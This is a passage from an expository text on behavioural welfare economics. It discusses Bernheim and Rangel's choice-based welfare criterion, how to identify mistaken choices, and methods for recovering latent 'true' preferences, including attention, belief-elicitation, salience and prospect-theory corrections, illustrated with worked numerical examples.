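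Suppose she has 100 units to spread over three periods, the interest rate is zero and u(c) = √c. With the same β and δ as before, U₁ is greatest when she consumes about 52 units in period 1. Under the long-run criterion, the best amount is about 41. Under both, she splits the rest between periods 2 and 3 in the ratio 100 to 81. The two criteria differ only in the share that goes to the first period, so if that period is a few hours out of a lifetime, the resulting plans are almost the same.

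Critics ask why the first self should have this privilege. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer find it odd for a planner to protect the interests of past selves who no longer exist. Bernheim and Rangel give a partial answer in their Theorem 12. They start from the fact that nobody can choose past consumption, so no choice can reveal how a later self feels about it. They therefore call a plan robustly optimal only if it is a multi-self Pareto optimum however the later selves feel about the past. The theorem shows that these plans are exactly the optimal ones under P* with full-commitment choices.

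In the earlier example, the period-2 self might be so glad to have had 7 units in period 1 that she doesn't mind having nothing left. If the period-3 self felt the same way, all three selves would prefer the 7 units to the 10, so the 10 units aren't robustly optimal. The first self's preference prevails because she has no past for the planner to be ignorant about. This is a weak reason to favour her if the planner believes that later selves would mind.

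In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) make the more specific assumption that each self gives past consumption either a fixed positive weight or none. They then ask when committing to the initial plan would leave every self better off than having no commitment. In one example, a tree bears a piece of fruit each period, and the fruit tastes twice as good if left on the branch for one more period. Each self discounts future consumption by a factor β of 0.4, with no further discounting by δ, so it eats the fruit unripe.

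With three periods, consumption is 1, 1 and 0 without commitment, and 0, 2 and 2 with it. The first self gives up her unripe fruit but gains ripe fruit in both later periods, which raises her total from 1.4 to 1.6. The other two selves also prefer commitment, as long as they give past consumption less weight than present consumption. With only two periods, the first self would lose, because she would give up 1 unit for a future benefit worth 0.8. Caliendo and Findley find that commitment makes every self better off once there are enough periods, and that in their examples a small number is often enough. This is good evidence that a commitment device can be better than uncontrolled impatience, but it doesn't show that the first self's favourite plan is the best one, because other plans might also leave every self better off.

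Theorem 11 also depends on its assumption that the person can already consume something when she makes her first choice. If she could instead commit one period before she could consume anything, she would choose 10 units in period 3 over 7 in period 1, but in period 1 she would choose the 7. Both are full-commitment choices between the same two plans, so P* would no longer rank the 7 units above the 10.

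### Market efficiency without consistent consumers

According to the first welfare theorem of standard economics, competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions, meaning that no rearrangement of production and consumption could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 7 extends a version of this result to people who choose inconsistently. Here, an outcome is efficient if no feasible alternative ranks above it under every person's own P*. The theorem holds however inconsistent consumers are, provided that firms maximise profits, markets clear and every choice belongs to the welfare-relevant domain.

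The proof is short. Suppose some feasible alternative ranked above the market outcome for everyone.

1. Each person's share of the alternative must cost more than what she bought. Otherwise she could have afforded it, and P* cannot rank it above something she chose when it was available.
2. The alternative as a whole is therefore worth more at market prices than the actual outcome.
3. To produce it, at least one firm would have to adopt a more profitable plan than the one it chose, which contradicts the assumption that firms maximise profits.

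The result is very general partly because the standard is easy to meet. The less P* ranks, the harder it is to find an alternative that ranks higher for everyone. Suppose a shop shows the shopper an anchor of 1.5 when the price of z is $2, and she buys about 8.7 units instead of 8. The outcome is still efficient under the theorem, as it would be if an anchor of 0.8 cut her purchase to 7.5 units. Bernheim accepts that the set of optimal outcomes can be extremely large when people's choices conflict severely.

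Monopoly, pollution and other standard market failures can still make the outcome inefficient, and an efficient outcome may be very unequal. The theorem also no longer applies if the planner excludes some choices. If he decided that an anchor of 1.5 had misled the shopper and removed her choices under it, another outcome might rank above the market outcome under P*. Bernheim and Rangel regard this as a new class of potential market failure, and give addiction as an example.

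## Deciding which circumstances and which choices count

A planner who ignores what the shopper buys under an anchor of 1.5 has judged that the anchor is an ancillary condition rather than part of what she is buying, and that her choices under it are a poor guide to her welfare. He has to make both judgements before he can use the unambiguous choice relation, P*, because it is defined only once he has specified what the options are and which choices belong to the welfare-relevant domain.

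### The delegation test

The planner could make almost any conflict disappear by describing the options in more detail. Suppose an office worker is ordering a snack for a fixed hour next week. She orders an apple if asked after lunch and a Mars bar if asked late in the afternoon. If the planner treats an apple ordered after lunch as a different option from an apple ordered later, the worker has never chosen differently from the same options. But her choices are then useless to the planner. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, if every feature of a situation counted as part of the options, each option would be available in only one situation.

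They suggest drawing the line by considering what changes when the person delegates the decision to a planner. If the planner has to give someone a red car or a green car, the colour stays the same whoever chooses, so he can treat it as part of the option and ask which car she would take. But "chosen by me today" becomes "chosen by the planner today" once he decides for her, and she could never have chosen that option herself. To learn from her choices, he has to leave that feature out of the options and treat it as an ancillary condition.

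The time of choice fails the test for this reason. Suppose someone picks y over x on Monday, for delivery on Tuesday, but picks x over y on Tuesday. One could include the date of choice in each option's description without specifying who chooses, so that the options are "x chosen on Tuesday" and so on. The planner would then match her choices, giving her y if he decided on Monday and x if he decided on Tuesday. Bernheim and Rangel note that nobody who studies such reversals adopts this standard. Choosing on Tuesday matters to her because the reward is in front of her, but it doesn't have the same significance for a planner.

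The test identifies the features a planner must ignore if he is to be guided by a person's choices, but it doesn't show that the person is indifferent to them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim recommends assuming that people care about the circumstances of a choice only insofar as these affect what they choose, because this is the least problematic way to get a usable method. He accepts that a planner may need to ask people what they care about. Bernheim and Rangel also allow planners to classify features differently, since P* can be applied under any classification.

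### When people care about the act of choosing

The recommended assumption is sometimes false. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) uses an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love someone else to give her all of it, but she would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally.

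Suppose Norma values having all the money at 10 and having half at 5, but keeping everything when she could have shared causes guilt that lowers her welfare by 6. She shares, because 5 is more than 4. Another person, who values an equal split at 10 and keeping everything at 5, and feels no guilt, also shares. Giving all the money to each of them would make Norma better off and the other person worse off, even though their choices are identical. P* ranks sharing above keeping for both. Since Norma's choices never conflict, the planner cannot tell from them that he may have misread her.

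Offering Norma the chance to hand the decision to someone who will certainly keep everything for her won't help him learn more if she would feel just as guilty about handing it over. Several studies have assumed that such feelings fade when people choose between decisions rather than between outcomes. If someone is indifferent between receiving $2 and making a decision that will reliably earn them $3, these studies infer that making the decision is as bad for them as losing $1.

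Bernheim and colleagues prove that choice data cannot support the assumption. They write a person's utility as

V = u(x) + π₁(x, M₁) + π₂(M₁, M₂) + ….

Here x is what she gets, M₁ is the menu from which she picks it, and M₂ is the collection of menus from which she picks M₁. Each π is what she feels about choosing at that level, and is zero if there is only one thing to pick. The planner needs to know u, because it ranks the outcomes he might impose. But any other function ũ fits her choices equally well:

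1. Replace u with ũ, and adjust π₁ to cancel the difference whenever M₁ contains more than one item. Her choices from ordinary menus stay the same.
2. The adjustment is impossible when M₁ contains only x, because π₁ must then be zero. The value of facing that menu therefore changes.
3. She can reveal the change only by choosing between that menu and others. When she does, an adjustment to π₂ cancels it.
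4. The same step works at every higher level.

The planner can identify u by assuming that feelings about choosing stop mattering at some level, but he cannot test this assumption using choices up to that level.

Bernheim and colleagues address this by combining choices with reports of feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner. In one round they could take $2.00 and leave the partner $0.50, or take $4.00 and leave nothing. In other rounds a computer imposed one of the allocations. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and four other reactions on a five-point scale. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much weight participants gave each reaction, then applied those weights to the allocations the computer had imposed.

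Participants were better off with any allocation when the computer imposed it, without revealing the alternative, than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal allocations. Their choices between two allocations therefore overstated how much they would gain if someone else imposed the more equal one, and a planner who relied on those choices could even rank the two in the wrong order.

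This result depends on the assumption that people care only about their own mental states. Someone may share because she wants her friend to have the money, and may want the planner to share it even if she never finds out, but the method can't account for that wish. The identification problem doesn't depend on this assumption, and it extends well beyond guilt. Every choice is an exercise of autonomy, so we can't infer from people's choices how they would feel if a government restricted their options. In surveys that accompanied the experiment, people expected to benefit more from measures such as higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early when joining was voluntary than when it was mandatory.

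The delegation test seems safe enough for mugs and snacks. A mug is much the same whoever hands it over, and few people feel guilty about choosing one.

### Suspect choices

Second, the planner must judge which choices to remove. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice situation suspect if the person believes she is choosing from one set of options when she is really choosing from another. She may have overlooked some options, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted what an option would lead to.

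Finding such errors usually requires evidence other than choices. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. His choices alone don't show which of the two the planner should trust. If the planner learns that the room was dark, or that the man is blind, the planner has a good reason to trust the choice of x. Bernheim and Rangel apply this reasoning to addiction. They cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, and conclude that the planner should disregard choices addicts make in the presence of those cues.

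They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect. The person is wrong about her options, but her choice may be sensible given what she believes. Their best-known example is the American visitor to London who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, although he knows the traffic comes from the right.

The planner cannot call the visitor's choice a mistake on the grounds that he wants to stay alive, because his preferences are what the planner is trying to infer. Bernheim's later treatment of the example relies instead on two kinds of evidence. First, the visitor looked the wrong way, and may say afterwards that he thought it was safe to cross, so he misunderstood what stepping out would lead to. Second, he waits when he does notice the traffic.

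To treat a choice as a mistake, a planner needs evidence both that the person misunderstood her options and that she would have chosen differently had she understood them. Suppose Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears, and takes the yellow one because she misremembers it as containing bananas. If she prefers pears to apples, she still picked the right box, so her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both. Regret alone would not be enough, because she may have changed her mind about apples. The planner doesn't have to know that she expected bananas, only that she was wrong about what the yellow box contained and would otherwise have taken the red one.

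This gives the planner a principled reason to exclude the choice of the electricity customer who switched tariffs to save money and ended up paying more. He can ask her which tariff she thought was cheaper and check her answer against the bills. The same definition does not settle the value of the mug. Sellers and choosers can see the mug and understand what $5 is, so both valuations stay in the domain unless further evidence shows that one group has misunderstood something.

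Sometimes a situation obviously makes understanding difficult, even without hard evidence. Bernheim and Rangel would let the planner provisionally treat it as suspect, exclude the choices made in it, and report how his conclusions change if he includes them. For people with severe dementia, nearly every situation may be suspect. In such cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest replacing the excluded choices with those of similar people who can still process the information.

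### Why consistency is not enough

The planner can't decide whether to trust the student's choices as a seller or as a chooser by removing choices until the rest are consistent, because the choices she would make within either role are all consistent with one another.

Choices can also be consistent but mistaken. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe a man who prefers oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but always mistakes apples for oranges and so chooses apples over bananas. His choices satisfy the weak axiom, so a planner who checked only for consistency would keep giving him apples, the fruit he likes least.

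Counting how often a person chooses each option works no better. As with the beta-delta chooser, the result depends on what the planner counts, and the rarer choice may be the better guide to welfare. The planner can also create as many ancillary conditions as he likes, for instance by printing the same menu in a hundred typefaces, so the number of situations in which the person chooses an option means very little.

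Bernheim and Rangel also consider trusting only simple choices, such as one-off choices between two options. This is plausible if people understand simple problems better. But choices between pairs of options can form a cycle, as in Example 1.

### Choosing which choice should count

Bernheim and Rangel argue that a planner can't settle the conflict by asking the student whether he should follow the choice she makes as a seller or the one she makes as a chooser, though a planner who respects choice might want to ask. They call her answer a meta-choice.

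A meta-choice is just another choice situation, in which the person chooses in stages. Adding it to the domain never helps P* rank more options. For that, the planner must also remove the choice that she rejected, and then he has to explain why a meta-choice deserves more authority than an ordinary choice. If he appeals to a further choice between the meta-choice and the one he removed, he has to justify the authority of that further choice too. There is no natural place to stop, and each new choice might reverse the last.

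This argument shows that choices alone can't justify deferring to meta-choices, but they can't justify any other kind of pruning either. Bernheim and Rangel remove the pedestrian's choice because of evidence about what he noticed and a judgement that a misinformed choice deserves less weight. A planner could similarly hold that people are entitled to decide which of their choices should bind them. He would have to defend this as a moral principle, but he could do so without appealing to an endless series of further choices. If someone gave the same answer at every level the planner asked about, the possibility of asking once more would be a weak reason to ignore her.

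Bernheim and Rangel have a better objection for choices over time. No later than Monday, the person must decide whether Monday's or Tuesday's choice should count. She is then at a distance from the reward, as she is when she makes Monday's choice, so her decision cannot settle whether distance improves her judgement. The mug example raises a similar difficulty. The planner could consult the student before anyone assigns the roles, but she would then have no mug, just like a chooser.

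Hunger is a more promising case. A planner could ask the Amsterdam workers, both when they are hungry and when they are full, what time of day they would like to place future orders. If they gave the same answer both times, the planner could not dismiss it as an effect of hunger, but he would still need a reason to give it priority.

Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that meta-choices can be informative, but give two examples of how they can go wrong. In the first, shiny wrappers make a shopper ignore everything else on the shelf. If this happens only when he sees the wrappers, he can sensibly choose in advance to shop where all the wrappers are dull. If just thinking about shiny wrappers has the same effect, his advance choice is no more reliable than the one he makes in the shop.

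The second example is a choice between a history test and a biology test. Each has 100 questions and pays $1 per correct answer. Norma would get 80 right in history and 85 in biology, so switching from history to biology is worth $5 to her. But she expects to get 70 in history and 95 in biology, so she would pay up to $25 to switch. Here the choice between tests introduces an error of its own. The planner should therefore check whether people understand a meta-choice, as he would for any other choice.

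### Bernheim's change of position

In their 2008 paper, Bernheim and Rangel suggested that choices should guide the planner simply because they are choices. Bernheim kept P* and the welfare-relevant domain, but by 2016 he argued instead that choices deserve respect because they express people's judgements about their own well-being.

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, which are about outcomes a person values for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which are about the means to those outcomes. If Norma cares only about getting fruit she likes, her preference for apples over pears is a direct judgement and her choice of the yellow box is an indirect one. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has given good reasons to distrust some indirect judgements but no direct ones. An economist who thinks Norma likes apples too much merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life,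 which is for her to decide.

This position doesn't require people to have consistent preferences. At a given moment a person may be worried about money, pleased with the wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, with no overall sensation of how well she is doing. Bernheim thinks it likely that people weigh these feelings only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights vary with the context. If so, the student may be well informed and sincere in both of her valuations of the mug.

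Even if a person constructs her choices on the spot, as she does her answers to a happiness survey, Bernheim argues that a planner should rely on the choices. The planner has to select something for her, which is what she does when she chooses, whereas in a survey she only selects words. At a party, Norma might say that wine would make her happier but still take a soda because she has to drive home. Her choice reflects something that matters to her and that her idea of "happier" leaves out.

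Bernheim and Taubinsky then restrict what the planner may remove. They write a decision as choosing an action x from a set X to maximise u(g(x)), where g gives the outcome of each action and u is the person's judgement of that outcome. Someone who objects to her choice must be making one of four claims:

- she is wrong about which actions are available (X);
- she is wrong about what they lead to (g);
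- she has failed to pick the action that is best by her own standard;
- she has the wrong standard (u).

The first two claims describe misunderstandings, and they justify disregarding a choice if she would choose differently without the misunderstanding. The fourth is paternalism, which Bernheim and Taubinsky reject. People who blame a choice on weakness of will usually think they are making the third claim, that she fell short of her own standard. But they can't know this unless they know what her standard is, and she may have one standard in advance and another at lunchtime. Bernheim and Taubinsky conclude that such critics are usually making the fourth claim without realising it.

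This is stricter than the 2008 position, which let a planner remove staged choices because they lacked a single coherent perspective. Suppose Norma plans to have salad for lunch and then orders pizza, knowing exactly what both will do for her. Neither choice is an identifiable mistake, so the planner keeps both. He may still be able to say that she is better off with salad and 50 cents than with pizza, and worse off with salad than with pizza and 75 cents, but he can't say that she should have stuck to the salad.

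### Whether pruning brings true preferences back

Many economists define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from choices that aren't mistaken, which is circular. Infante and colleagues argue that pruning is a way of purifying preferences, so Bernheim may seem only to have hidden this circularity.

Bernheim answers that the planner identifies a mistake by comparing the person's beliefs with the facts. The planner can show that a bus was coming and that the pedestrian didn't see it, without any theory of what the pedestrian really wants. The planner can also stop removing choices while some of those left still conflict. Someone trying to recover true preferences has to keep removing choices until the rest are consistent, whether or not there is evidence for removing them. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather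 at the moment of choice affected decisions that had no immediate consequences. An economist who insists on consistency must decide whether rain or sunshine distorts people's judgement, while Bernheim can keep both sets of choices.

Suppose a man never orders salad, and an economist claims that he prefers it but that habit stops him from ordering it. As a further safeguard, Bernheim rejects such a claim unless the man would choose salad in some real or at least conceivable setting.

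This answer works well for buses and boxes of fruit, but less well when the belief is about the person's own feelings. Bernheim allows that people may value fruit only for the mental states it produces. If so, an order for a Mars bar is an indirect judgement, and a worker who overestimates how much she will enjoy it has misunderstood her options. To show this, the planner has to find out how much she does enjoy it, which he can't check by inspection as he can the contents of a box. Bernheim assumes that people who have eaten apples, pears and bananas often enough know what to expect, which is reasonable for fruit.

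It is less reasonable for something like a long commute, which people may badly misjudge before trying it. For such cases, Bernheim would let the planner use commuters' reports of their well-being to predict where people would choose to live if they knew what the journey was like. He still wouldn't have to assume that they have consistent preferences, but he would be replacing people's actual choices with his estimate of what they would choose if they were better informed. This is very close to what economists do when they try to recover latent preferences.

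## Latent true preferences and the methods for recovering them

A latent preference is the consistent ranking that supposedly lies behind a person's conflicting choices. Preference purification, a term Infante and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means reconstructing that ranking by removing the supposed effects of error from the person's choices. A latent preference doesn't change when a chooser becomes a seller, so an economist who purifies the student's preferences, unlike Bernheim, has to arrive at a single value for the mug.

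### What "true preference" can mean

A person's true preference can mean what she would choose if she made no errors, what she would endorse on reflection, or what is good for her. These often coincide. For example, a customer might switch to a more expensive electricity tariff because she misread her bills. She would choose the cheaper tariff if she read them correctly, would endorse that choice if someone showed her the figures, and would be better off with it.

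What a person would choose with correct beliefs, what she would choose on reflection, and what is good for her can also differ. An office worker might eat a Mars bar every afternoon, knowing exactly what it will do for her. Correcting her beliefs would change nothing, yet if asked to think about it, she might say she would rather have the apple. A composer might ruin her health to finish an opera, fully informed and without regret. Neither correcting her beliefs nor asking her to reflect would change her choice, but we can still doubt that it was good for her.

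*When Choices Are Mistakes* provides some evidence about what people endorse on reflection. In its laboratory experiment, subjects had an incentive to say which consistency rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices to follow the rules, so for them the inconsistency was a mistake by their own standards.

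In one version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Someone who wants to follow the theory can reverse either choice.

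### The cafeteria and "as judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for basing policy on what people would choose without error. Their example, from a 2003 paper and their book *Nudge* (2008), is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever is most prominent on the counter. The food has to go in some order, so the director can't avoid influencing them. She could choose the order she thinks will make them best off, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein argue that the second aim is incoherent, since what the customers would choose depends on the order. They conclude that the director should aim at the customers' welfare, and that paternalism of this kind is unavoidable.

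The stated aim of *Nudge* is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't making a mistake, because she wants the chocolate and will enjoy it, but the parent overrules her. The cafeteria director in *Nudge*, by contrast, is supposed to help customers get what they themselves think best.

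The director can't infer customers' own judgement from their choices, because those choices vary with the display. Thaler and Sunstein respond by appealing to error, saying that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues take this to mean that a customer's own judgement is the preference he would reveal under these conditions. On this reading, the director should work out what that preference would be and arrange the counter accordingly.

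This helps her only if a customer with these powers would choose the same food whatever the display. If he too would take whichever of the cake and fruit was at the front, she would have the same problem as before. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume his choices would be consistent but do not defend that assumption, and it is not obvious that better reasoning would make them so.

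The two halves of the argument are also in some tension. Thaler and Sunstein say the director can't simply defer to her customers because they have no well-formed preferences before she arranges the food. But their claim that she respects the customers' judgement requires the customers to have such preferences, at least in the sense that error-free reasoning would lead to them.

Thaler and Sunstein could avoid the difficulty by judging meals on an objective standard such as health. But Infante and colleagues observe that it would then be pointless to ask what the customers would choose if they reasoned perfectly. The director could consult a nutritionist instead, and her position would be closer to the parent's.

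### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman says more than Thaler and Sunstein about what a latent preference would be. In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, he defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after considering everything she thinks relevant to their value. On this account, preferences are more like judgements than feelings, and people form them by reasoning.

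Hausman uses the definition to explain why economists expect rational preferences to be consistent. If x is more valuable than y all things considered, and y is more valuable than z, then x must be more valuable than z. Jill's preferences can settle all her choices only if she can compare every pair of options, though Hausman doesn't claim that logic requires her to be able to. Her ranking also shouldn't depend on the context, because a total evaluation excludes factors that ought to be irrelevant.

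On this account, the student who turns down $5 for the mug as a seller but takes the $5 over the mug as a chooser has failed at least once to act on a total evaluation. That is plausible if she would be embarrassed to learn what had moved her, but less plausible if she thinks that owning a mug makes it worth more to her. The definition refers only to what she considers relevant, so to call her inconsistent Hausman needs the ban on context-dependence, which refers to what ought to be relevant.

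Jill's preferences reflect everything she cares about, which can include things other than her own good. She might prefer spending her savings on a friend's operation to spending them on a holiday, and be worse off as a result. Hausman therefore denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. But he thinks preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people's preferences usually depend heavily on reasonable beliefs about what will benefit them.

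Purification is therefore a way to improve the evidence about welfare. If Jill misunderstood the options, her ranking is weak evidence of what would benefit her, and correcting the misunderstanding makes it stronger. But a planner who accepts Hausman's view also has to ask whether Jill was thinking mainly of her own benefit and whether she is a good judge of it. A better measure of welfare also doesn't settle what a government should do with it. Hausman supports purification as a tool of measurement but has serious reservations about nudges.

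### Choices made with limited attention

To infer a latent preference from a person's choices, economists need a model of how the preference leads to those choices. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe a model in which the frame, or ancillary condition, is the number of options the person can consider. She considers that many options, in the order set by her attention ordering, and chooses the one that ranks highest in her preference ordering.

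Suppose a cafeteria customer notices cake first, then sandwiches, then salad, but likes them in the opposite order. She takes the cake if she can consider only one item, the sandwich if she can consider two, and the salad if she can consider all three. An economist can recover both orderings as follows.

1. Offer her each pair of items when she can consider only one. She takes whichever she notices first, so three choices give her attention ordering.
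2. Offer her each pair when she can consider both. She takes whichever she likes better, so three more choices give her preference ordering.
3. Use the two orderings to predict what she takes from larger sets, and check whether she does.

Salant and Rubinstein prove that a person's choices fit this model if and only if they satisfy three conditions. One condition is that if she chooses cake over salad when she can consider only one item, she never chooses salad from a larger set that includes cake under the same limit.

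The economist has to know how many items she considered. Otherwise he sees only that she sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the salad. P* ranks one item above another here only if she both notices it first and likes it better, so it would rank nothing in this example. Salant and Rubinstein note that such a ranking treats the order in which she notices items the same as the order in which she likes them, although only the second expresses what she wants. Bernheim and Rangel could reach the same answer as the model by pruning every choice in which she overlooked something.

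In this model, her only error is to leave some options out before she compares the rest. In other models, much less of a person's preferences can be recovered from her choices. Salant and Rubinstein also describe a person who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. She may like some of the acceptable options much more than others, and a planner who knew which ones would put them first. But reordering the list would not reveal her favourite, because she always takes whichever acceptable option comes first.

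Salant and Rubinstein themselves are wary of using such models to judge welfare. They think equating choice with well-being requires a strong assumption, and that the two are in principle independent. In a separate essay, they describe "mental preferences", attitudes a person can have without facing any choice, such as liking one season better than another.

### Inferring mistaken beliefs from bets

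A person who considers every option may still be wrong about what is likely to happen. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose to identify such errors by using bets to find out what the person believes and comparing her beliefs with the true probabilities. They then look for a theory of her preferences and mistakes that explains her bets and as much of her other behaviour as possible.

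To measure a subject's belief that the next toss of a fair coin will be tails, the experimenter would ask her to name a cutoff q between 0 and 1, and then draw a number r at random. If r is below q, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails. Otherwise, she wins $1 with probability r if it lands heads. If she thinks tails has probability p, her chance of winning is p(1 − r) when she bets on tails and (1 − p)r when she bets on heads, so the bet on tails is better exactly when p is greater than r. She therefore does best by naming p as her cutoff. This requires only that she prefers a higher chance of winning and values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands.

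Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman, Fiona, who names 0.50 before any tosses, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. They think it much more sensible to conclude that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads, than that she enjoys betting on a change.

Her other choices then make sense. After six heads, Fiona chooses between gambles as if maximising

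0.45√h + 0.55√t,

where h and t are the dollars she receives for heads and tails. She would therefore take $9 for heads and $11 for tails over $11 for heads and $9.20 for tails, even though the latter pays more on average and is less risky. Her friend Giles, who knows that each side has probability 0.5, would choose the other way. To purify Fiona's preferences, the economist keeps her square roots and replaces her probabilities with 0.5. Her latent preferences turn out to be the same as Giles's.

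Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person has coherent goals and pursues them sensibly given her beliefs, so her mistakes come from false beliefs about events. They think the method is more useful in practice for studying small investors who trade so often that the costs greatly reduce their returns. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate how well the shares they buy will perform. If they also bet that those shares will outperform others, overestimation becomes the more likely explanation. But such bets are harder to interpret than bets on a coin, because an investor who already owns shares needs money more when the market falls and may bet on a fall as insurance.

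A person can also be wrong about her own future choices. Kőszegi and Rabin would let someone attach a small payment to the dish she expects to choose later. If she bets on a full main course when she is hungry and a starter when she is full, but later chooses according to how hungry she is then, she has mispredicted herself. They explain this by projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much her tastes will change with her hunger.

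This suggests a way to decide between the Amsterdam workers' conflicting orders. If a hungry person knows what food is worth to someone hungry, the planner should trust orders placed in the late afternoon for snacks due in the late afternoon, and orders placed after lunch for snacks due after lunch. Kőszegi and Rabin add a common measure for comparing the two states. The planner could ask how much retirement saving a worker would give up for a better snack when she is hungry, and how much when she is full.

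But a planner can know that someone has made a mistake without knowing what kind. A pregnant woman may expect and want to give birth without anaesthetic, but ask for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she lost her self-control. Kőszegi and Rabin take this problem seriously, and hope that the two theories' other predictions will show which one applies.

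### Attributes that stand out

People can also know all the relevant facts but give some of them too much weight. Infante and colleagues discuss a model of this kind by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2013). A consumer sees each product as a bundle of attributes, such as quality and price, and pays most attention to whichever attribute is furthest from its average among the products on offer. A rational consumer would give each attribute a constant weight. Bordalo and colleagues treat those constant weights as the consumer's true valuations and any departure from them as a distortion.

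Suppose one jacket costs $50 and lasts twelve winters, and another costs $35 and lasts ten. The shopper's latent value for a winter of wear is $10, so the two extra winters are worth $20 to her and she ought to pay the extra $15. But each price differs from the average price by 18 per cent, while each lifetime differs from the average lifetime by only 9 per cent, so price stands out. If this makes her count each dollar as $1.50, she will pay at most about $6.67 for an extra winter, or $13.33 for two, and she buys the cheaper jacket.

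If both prices rise by $50, each is only 8 per cent from their average, so durability stands out instead. If she then weights durability by one and a half, she will pay up to $15 for an extra winter, and she buys the better jacket, which still costs $15 more.

An economist who observes many such choices can estimate both figures. If each attribute gets the same boost when it stands out, the boost divides her latent value in one case and multiplies it in the other. Multiplying $6.67 by $15 cancels the boost, and the square root of the product is her latent value, $10.

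She makes her error when she weighs the attributes, and the answer depends on the form that error takes. If prices distorted her judgement but durability did not, her choices in the expensive shop would be correct and a winter would be worth $15 to her. The economist gets $10 only by assuming that both sets of choices are wrong by the same factor.

### Ten years for certain or a chance of twenty

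A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions as a guide. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose a way to correct such answers. They regard expected utility as the right theory for making decisions under risk, but not as an accurate description of how people answer questions about risk. If the doctor assumes the patient's answers follow the theory, he may get her utilities wrong. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008) warn that this can lead to recommendations that are not in the person's best interests.

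The correction relies on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose between gambles. In that theory, people don't use probabilities as they are. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, writes the transformation as w(p), where p is the stated probability and w(p) is the decision weight it receives. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a version for gains:

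w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

This gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of about 0.19, a 50 per cent chance 0.42 and a 90 per cent chance 0.71. People with these weights give small chances too much influence and large ones too little, compared with expected utility.

Suppose a patient said she was indifferent between living ten years for certain and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of twenty years and otherwise immediate death. We set the utility of death at 0 and the utility of twenty years at 1. Without treatment, she will live for ten years. A new treatment offers a 45 per cent chance of twenty years and otherwise death.

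1. If she follows expected utility, ten years are worth as much to her as a 50 per cent chance of twenty, so u(10) = 0.50 × 1 = 0.50.
2. If she instead gives the 50 per cent chance a weight of 0.42, the same answer means that u(10) = 0.42 × 1 = 0.42.
3. The doctor values the treatment at its true probability, which gives 0.45 × 1 = 0.45.
4. On the uncorrected reading, 0.45 is less than 0.50, so he rejects the treatment. On the corrected reading, 0.45 is more than 0.42, so he accepts it.

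He uses the weight to interpret what she said but not to make the decision. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the error to how people process probabilities when they answer, and assume her utilities for years of life are sound.

The full method also corrects for loss aversion, which matters when a question makes one option feel like a possession. Suppose the doctor had offered ten years for certain and asked what chance of twenty years, with death as the alternative, would be equally good. The patient might take the ten years as her starting point, and see death as losing 0.42 and twenty years as gaining 0.58. If losses count double and we ignore probability weighting, she is indifferent when 0.58p = 0.84(1 − p), or when p is about 59 per cent. Someone who assumed expected utility would conclude that u(10) was 0.59.

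Before anyone made these corrections, researchers had found that different questions produced systematically different utilities, although under expected utility they should have agreed. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the corrections removed the discrepancies between the method that varies the certain outcome and the method that varies the probability. This supports the model, though two methods can agree on a figure that does not reflect what the patient really values. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema later jointly measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the changing value of extra years, and used all three to correct people's valuations of ill health.

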